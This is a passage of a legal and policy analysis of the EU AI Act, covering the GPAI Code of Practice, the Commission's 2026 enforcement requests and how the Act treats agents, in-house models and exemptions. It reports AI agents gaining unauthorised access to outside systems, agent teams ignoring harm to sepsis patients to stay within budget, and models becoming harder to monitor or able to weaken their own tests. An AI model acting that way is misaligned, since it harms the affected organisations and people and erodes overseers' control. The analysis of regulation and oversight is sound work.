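Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can help a beginner carry out a cyberattack but can't carry one out alone. The first company's framework requires extra safeguards before release if a model can help a beginner, while the second's requires them only if the model can complete the attack alone. Only the first company must then add safeguards before releasing its model.

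Both companies may have followed the Code, as long as each can justify its tiers. The AI Office can challenge the second company's limit, but it has no official number to hold the company to. The CV company has a similar freedom to judge its own remaining risk, but an error by the second company could hurt people who have never dealt with it or its customers.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) restricts this freedom. Appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with a less advanced method. A company that relied on a weak test while its competitors used a better one would need to explain why.

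Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic signed too. According to the European Commission's list, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code restricts innovation. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists major Chinese developers among the non-signatories.

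Article 55 still applies to Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may show compliance by appropriate means other than the code. Signing the code does not give a company complete legal protection either. The European Parliament explains that only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

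### The incidents of 2026 and the first enforcement

In the spring of 2026, the Commission still needed companies' consent to examine their models. OpenAI gave it access to a new model. Anthropic's Mythos had raised fears about cyberattacks, but a Commission spokesperson could say only that the Commission would obtain access to it "if needed" once its powers began in August, the IAPP reported.

Before August, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

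The Commission can now demand documents, question staff, examine models and order changes. It can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rules in force since 10 August cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate it (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

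Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

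In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. The spokesperson added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public over specific incidents.

By 9 October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Citing Euronews, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. On the same day, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

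In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which would weaken one of developers' main safeguards.

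Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Four months of enforcement have produced many questions, but no fines and no finding that anyone broke the rules. That isn't slow for an investigation of this kind, but the meaning of Article 55 is as open as it was in August.

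The incidents also exposed a weakness in the reporting duty. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so a company may have no clear deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that hurts no one. Safety engineers would want to know about these cases because the next incident may be worse.

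### Whether to trust the companies' statements

In a November 2026 open letter, the policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the letter urges EU leaders to follow up the requests for information with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also calls on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about computation and test results.

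The criticism is largely accurate. The company calculates its own training computation, chooses its limits, runs most of its own tests and writes the report. An outside evaluator sees what the company gives it access to. The law lets the AI Office check companies' claims by running its own evaluations, and punish false answers, but this requires staff. The office has about 40 safety staff out of 140 in all, according to Pisonero Hernández. If the lowest forecast for 2028 came true, each of the 40 would have to cover between two and three models, though outside experts could do some of the work and most older models would need little attention.

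Defenders of a flexible code also have a good argument. If the legislature had written a fixed test into the Act in 2024, it would have designed the test for models like GPT-4. Developers would now have to pass a test that revealed almost nothing about their newest models until the legislature amended the Act. A duty to follow the state of the art becomes stricter as researchers find better methods.

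A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter only as fast as the field's own practices do, and the companies subject to the rules employ many of the researchers who define those practices. If all these companies skipped an expensive test, it would be hard to fault any one of them.

The letter has the better case here because its main complaint is about who checks a company's test results, while this argument for flexibility concerns how the company runs the tests. The EU could let companies change their methods every month and still have the AI Office repeat a sample of their tests. The Commission's rules for evaluations already include protections for confidential information, which weakens the objection that this would expose a company's secrets.

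Some companies consider the existing rules excessive. Meta's refusal to sign is the clearest example. *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), an open letter from 59 leaders in science, technology and business, criticizes European regulation more broadly and lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as its first priority.

The complaint that the Code demands too much caution is strongest for a company whose model barely passes the threshold. If anyone can already use far stronger models, the world gains little from a full risk assessment of one that matches GPT-4, and the assessment would be expensive for a small developer. The Code's exceptions for similar, safer models help somewhat, and a better threshold would help more. The complaint is much weaker for the largest developers, because their agents broke into other organisations' systems while the Code was already in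 place.

### How much of the gap this chapter closes

Four cases show how the rules for models fit together with the high-risk rules:

| Harm | High-risk rules | Rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal attacks a hospital's computers with help from a leading model | Not covered | The provider must have assessed and reduced this risk |
| The criminal uses a small model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Article 55 applies only if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |
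| A general chatbot tells one patient the wrong dose | Usually not covered | Hardly covered, because the harm isn't large-scale |
| A CV ranker built on a leading model misjudges foreign diplomas | Covered from December 2027 | The ranker's provider gets technical information about the model |

The chapter adds most in the first case. It gives the EU legal power to address loss of control and models that help with weapons or cyberattacks. Recital 37 of the 2026 amendment lists none of these dangers among the reasons for the high-risk requirements. The EU's power here is also stronger in some respects than its power over hiring tools, because a regulator receives a report before release and can examine the model itself.

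The duty to assess and reduce risks doesn't guarantee that no harm will occur. A provider can carefully assess the risk to hospitals, reduce it by 90%, and still release a model that someone uses to attack one. If the model's weights were downloadable, the Commission couldn't get the copies back.

The gap in the second case is likely to grow as small models improve, unless the Commission adds capability benchmarks or designates models quickly. The chapter was not meant to solve the third case, and in the fourth it only supports the high-risk rules.

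Article 55 may also not cover the kind of case that prompted the Commission's questions. The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties start when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

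## AI agents, AI used inside laboratories, and exempt uses

The Hugging Face breach involved agents that chose their own steps and a model used only inside OpenAI. The legislature had not planned for either in any detail. It built the Act around tools that one company sells with instructions and another uses. It also deliberately exempted some uses, including military ones.

### Agents that choose their own steps

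An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending emails, and chooses most of those actions itself. Suppose the supermarket tells an agent to fill 20 warehouse jobs by the end of the month. The agent might write the advert, decide where to publish it, rank the applicants and reject most of them, although nobody asked for a ranking.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface that makes it an AI system. An agent that interacts with people therefore falls under the transparency duties, and one intended for a use listed in Annex III can be high-risk. A model's autonomy and its use of tools can also lead the Commission to designate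 it as posing a systemic risk.

The Commission calls these views preliminary. According to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, they prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. Software that uses a language model to infer its next action almost certainly qualifies. It is harder to decide how to apply duties that the legislature wrote for more predictable products.

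Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, examine that problem in detail, building on *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by the non-profit The Future Society. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, co-author Robin Staes-Polet argued that model providers bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that developers can best address some risks in the model itself, but add that a model's provider can't foresee every danger that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools.

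### A purpose fixed in advance

The European Commission's rule against splitting a tool into modules also covers linked agents, but only if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. It does not cover a genuinely separate function that has no influence on the decision, such as booking a meeting room.

This works when somebody intends a listed use. Suppose the supermarket buys a general office agent whose provider has clearly excluded decisions about staff, and tells it to cut the warehouse's costs by 5%. The agent compares the workers' output and drafts a list of people to dismiss. Evaluating workers is a listed use, but the provider excluded it and the supermarket never asked for it. An authority could argue that the supermarket changed the agent's purpose by acting on the list, and so took on a provider's duties. The supermarket could reply that it had only set a budget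 target. The draft's rule on linked agents doesn't settle the dispute, because the rule depends on what the system is intended to do.

Companies found classification hard even before agents became common. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The draft guidelines will have reduced that share, but agents are harder to classify because one agent can move between several uses in an afternoon.

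### An assessment before sale

Pre-sale checks suit products whose behaviour stays much the same, but an AI agent's behaviour depends heavily on the tools, information and people it encounters after sale.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Testing it at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how it performed at the Journal.

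Small error rates also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. A provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy for single steps and still mislead its customers about how reliably the agent completes long tasks.

For some tasks, nobody can define accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They think robustness, which Article 15 also requires, comes closer to what users need from an agent, though it is hard to achieve.

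Some lawyers and engineers go further. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a working paper by Luca Nannini and eight co-authors, maps the duties of companies that provide agents. In a summary, co-author Adam Leon Smith concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This seems right, since a provider can't show that a system still complies without knowing what has changed. But a provider can prevent much drift by fixing the model version, limiting the agent to approved tools and repeating its tests before adding new tools. The customer then gets a less adaptable agent, which may be a reasonable trade-off in hiring or credit.

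### Human review of each action

If the supermarket's agents take 5,000 actions a day and a recruiter spends 20 seconds on each, checking them all takes almost 28 hours. The recruiter also can't judge many of the actions in isolation. For example, opening a spreadsheet is harmless unless the agent is about to email it to the wrong person.

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to stop a high-risk system and reverse its output. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an automatic stop works only if somebody has predicted which events should trigger it, and that after some actions there is no earlier safe state to return to. For example, the supermarket can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a rejection email that 300 applicants have already read.

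*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that oversight that only reacts to an agent's behaviour has structural limits. It proposes that people set limits beforehand, supervise the agent while it runs and inspect its work afterwards. It considers this approach compatible with Article 14. Much of the work could fall to the deployer. Hacker and Holweg (2026) suggest a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

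With such a system, the supermarket might let its agent search for candidates freely, but require it to report each advert it publishes and get a recruiter's approval before rejecting anyone. The recruiter would then have a few dozen decisions to consider instead of 5,000 actions. This is the most practical of the proposals, but the recruiter would still need time and independent information to review each rejection, rather than approving 300 with one click.

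### When a team is less safe than one agent

Companies increasingly run agents in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group behaves as safely as a single agent built on the same model. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

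The agents could not both treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget, so they had to decide which goal mattered more. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. In a second task with the same kind of conflict, a news recommender had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation.

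In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The table compares the teams' software with a single agent's, in percentage points.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation among the 50 recommended articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 fewer | 3 more |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 fewer | 12 to 17 more |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 fewer | 12 to 17 more |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 fewer | 12 to 17 more |
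| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 fewer | 12 to 17 more |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They tested the finished software less often, and when they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

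Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

The study used only Claude models and deliberately set conflicting goals. It shows how teams of agents trade safety against cost, but it doesn't measure how often they cause harm in ordinary work. Still, it exposes a weakness in checking agents one at a time. A provider that sells nine linked agents for a listed use should have to assess them together. But if it assesses one agent and a customer later runs nine, perhaps nobody will have tested them as a team. Running the extra copies may count as a "substantial modification", which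 would give the customer a provider's duties, but the customer may not realise that copying an approved agent could have this effect.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly addresses how AI agents interact. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) notes that the Code lists collusion and poor coordination among the tendencies that developers must evaluate. However, *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati) finds no guidance in the Code on reducing risks that arise only between agents, when no single output is harmful. The paper adds that the Code doesn't settle whether model providers are responsible for such risks.

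### Models used only in-house

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. He also cites a 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

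In-house use matters more as models take over the work of building their successors. Pistillo notes that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in 2025. The company says AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Some of that work may involve models already on sale, which the Act clearly covers. But an unreleased model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, or weaken the tests meant to find it, before any customer has used either model.

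It is an open question whether the Act applies to in-house use, but the case that it does is fairly strong for AI systems. The Act covers providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that this can cover a developer that gives its European staff an internal agent. The Act may also apply if a laboratory based in California runs the agent there and its Paris office uses the results.

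That alone would achieve little, because AI research isn't a use listed in Annex III. The duties that matter most are those on systemic risk, and they apply to general-purpose models that a provider places "on the market". The provision that sets out which providers the Act covers mentions putting systems into service, but not general-purpose models. Pistillo discusses two ways around this:

- Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs access to code, computers and other tools to do research, so most in-house research models would qualify.
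- "Placing on the market" could itself include use within the provider's business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give use for "internal processes" as an example. But on this reading, there would be little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A leading laboratory would have a weak claim to this exemption, because work on its next commercial model is arguably essential to a product and, under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A better argument rests on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach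 the market. The laboratory could describe much of its in-house work in those terms.

The developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The preamble distinguishes this from product-oriented research. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it counts scaling up a factory process as product research. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a system that makes chips run more efficiently for the next training run.

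The analogy is helpful but imperfect. CERN's particle accelerator is enormous but serves pure science, so size is a poor way to tell research from product development. Purpose can be just as unclear, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product.

California's law SB 53 avoids the dispute by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice comes close in places. It counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must assess risks over a model's whole life, including its development. Before releasing a model, they must tell the AI Office how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to use AI to develop it further over the next six months.

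These reports accompany a model's release. If in-house use doesn't count as placing a model on the market, the AI Office may receive no report on a model that never leaves the laboratory, even if it does much of the company's research. However, Uuk reports that the office presented a review of recent developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's advisory forum in November.

### Uses that the legislature exempted

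Four of the exemptions in Article 2 matter most here, and each has limits:

| Exempt | When the Act applies after all |
|---|---|
| Systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Someone also sells or uses the system for another purpose |
| Systems and models made and used solely for scientific research | They also serve another purpose |
| Research, testing and development before release | The provider releases the system or tests it in real-world conditions |
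| Systems under a free and open-source licence | The system is high-risk, or falls under the bans or the transparency duties |

The CV company can try out an unfinished ranker on old applications without following the Act. If it lets the ranker help choose among real applicants, it is testing in real-world conditions and the exemption no longer applies. Tests that go wrong, such as those in which Claude gained access to outside organisations' systems, are harder to classify. Laws against computer intrusion may apply, but it is doubtful whether the Act's rules on real-world tests do, because those rules concern trials that a provider sets up deliberately.

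The open-source exemption is narrower than it sounds. A programmer who publishes a free tool for ranking job applicants still has a provider's duties, because the tool is high-risk. A free spam filter is exempt, but the Act would have required almost nothing of its provider anyway. The exemption is meant to encourage people to share software, and it gives up little protection.

The security exemption leaves out far more dangerous systems. It applies to armies, intelligence services and the private contractors working for them. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which limits what the EU can regulate. According to the Act's preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence, particularly where AI is involved in the use of lethal force.

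That explains why the legislature exempted these systems, but it doesn't make them safer. A program that picks out targets in drone footage can misidentify a person, much as a CV ranker can misread a diploma, with far worse results. The Act doesn't require the targeting program to be accurate, keep logs or have human oversight. The exemption covers AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry still has its duties as a model provider.

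The main objection is that software moves easily between security and civil use. Suppose an intelligence service buys a program that combines faces, phone records and travel data to find terrorists, then lends it to police looking for burglars. The Act then applies, even if the loan is temporary, and the police must make sure the program complies. But its developer may never have written a technical file or tested it for bias, and secrecy may prevent the regulator from learning of the loan.

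A government could also take a tool for screening migrants out of the Act's scope by declaring that it now serves only national security. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A migrant could use that ruling to challenge a false declaration, but would first have to find out that the tool exists.
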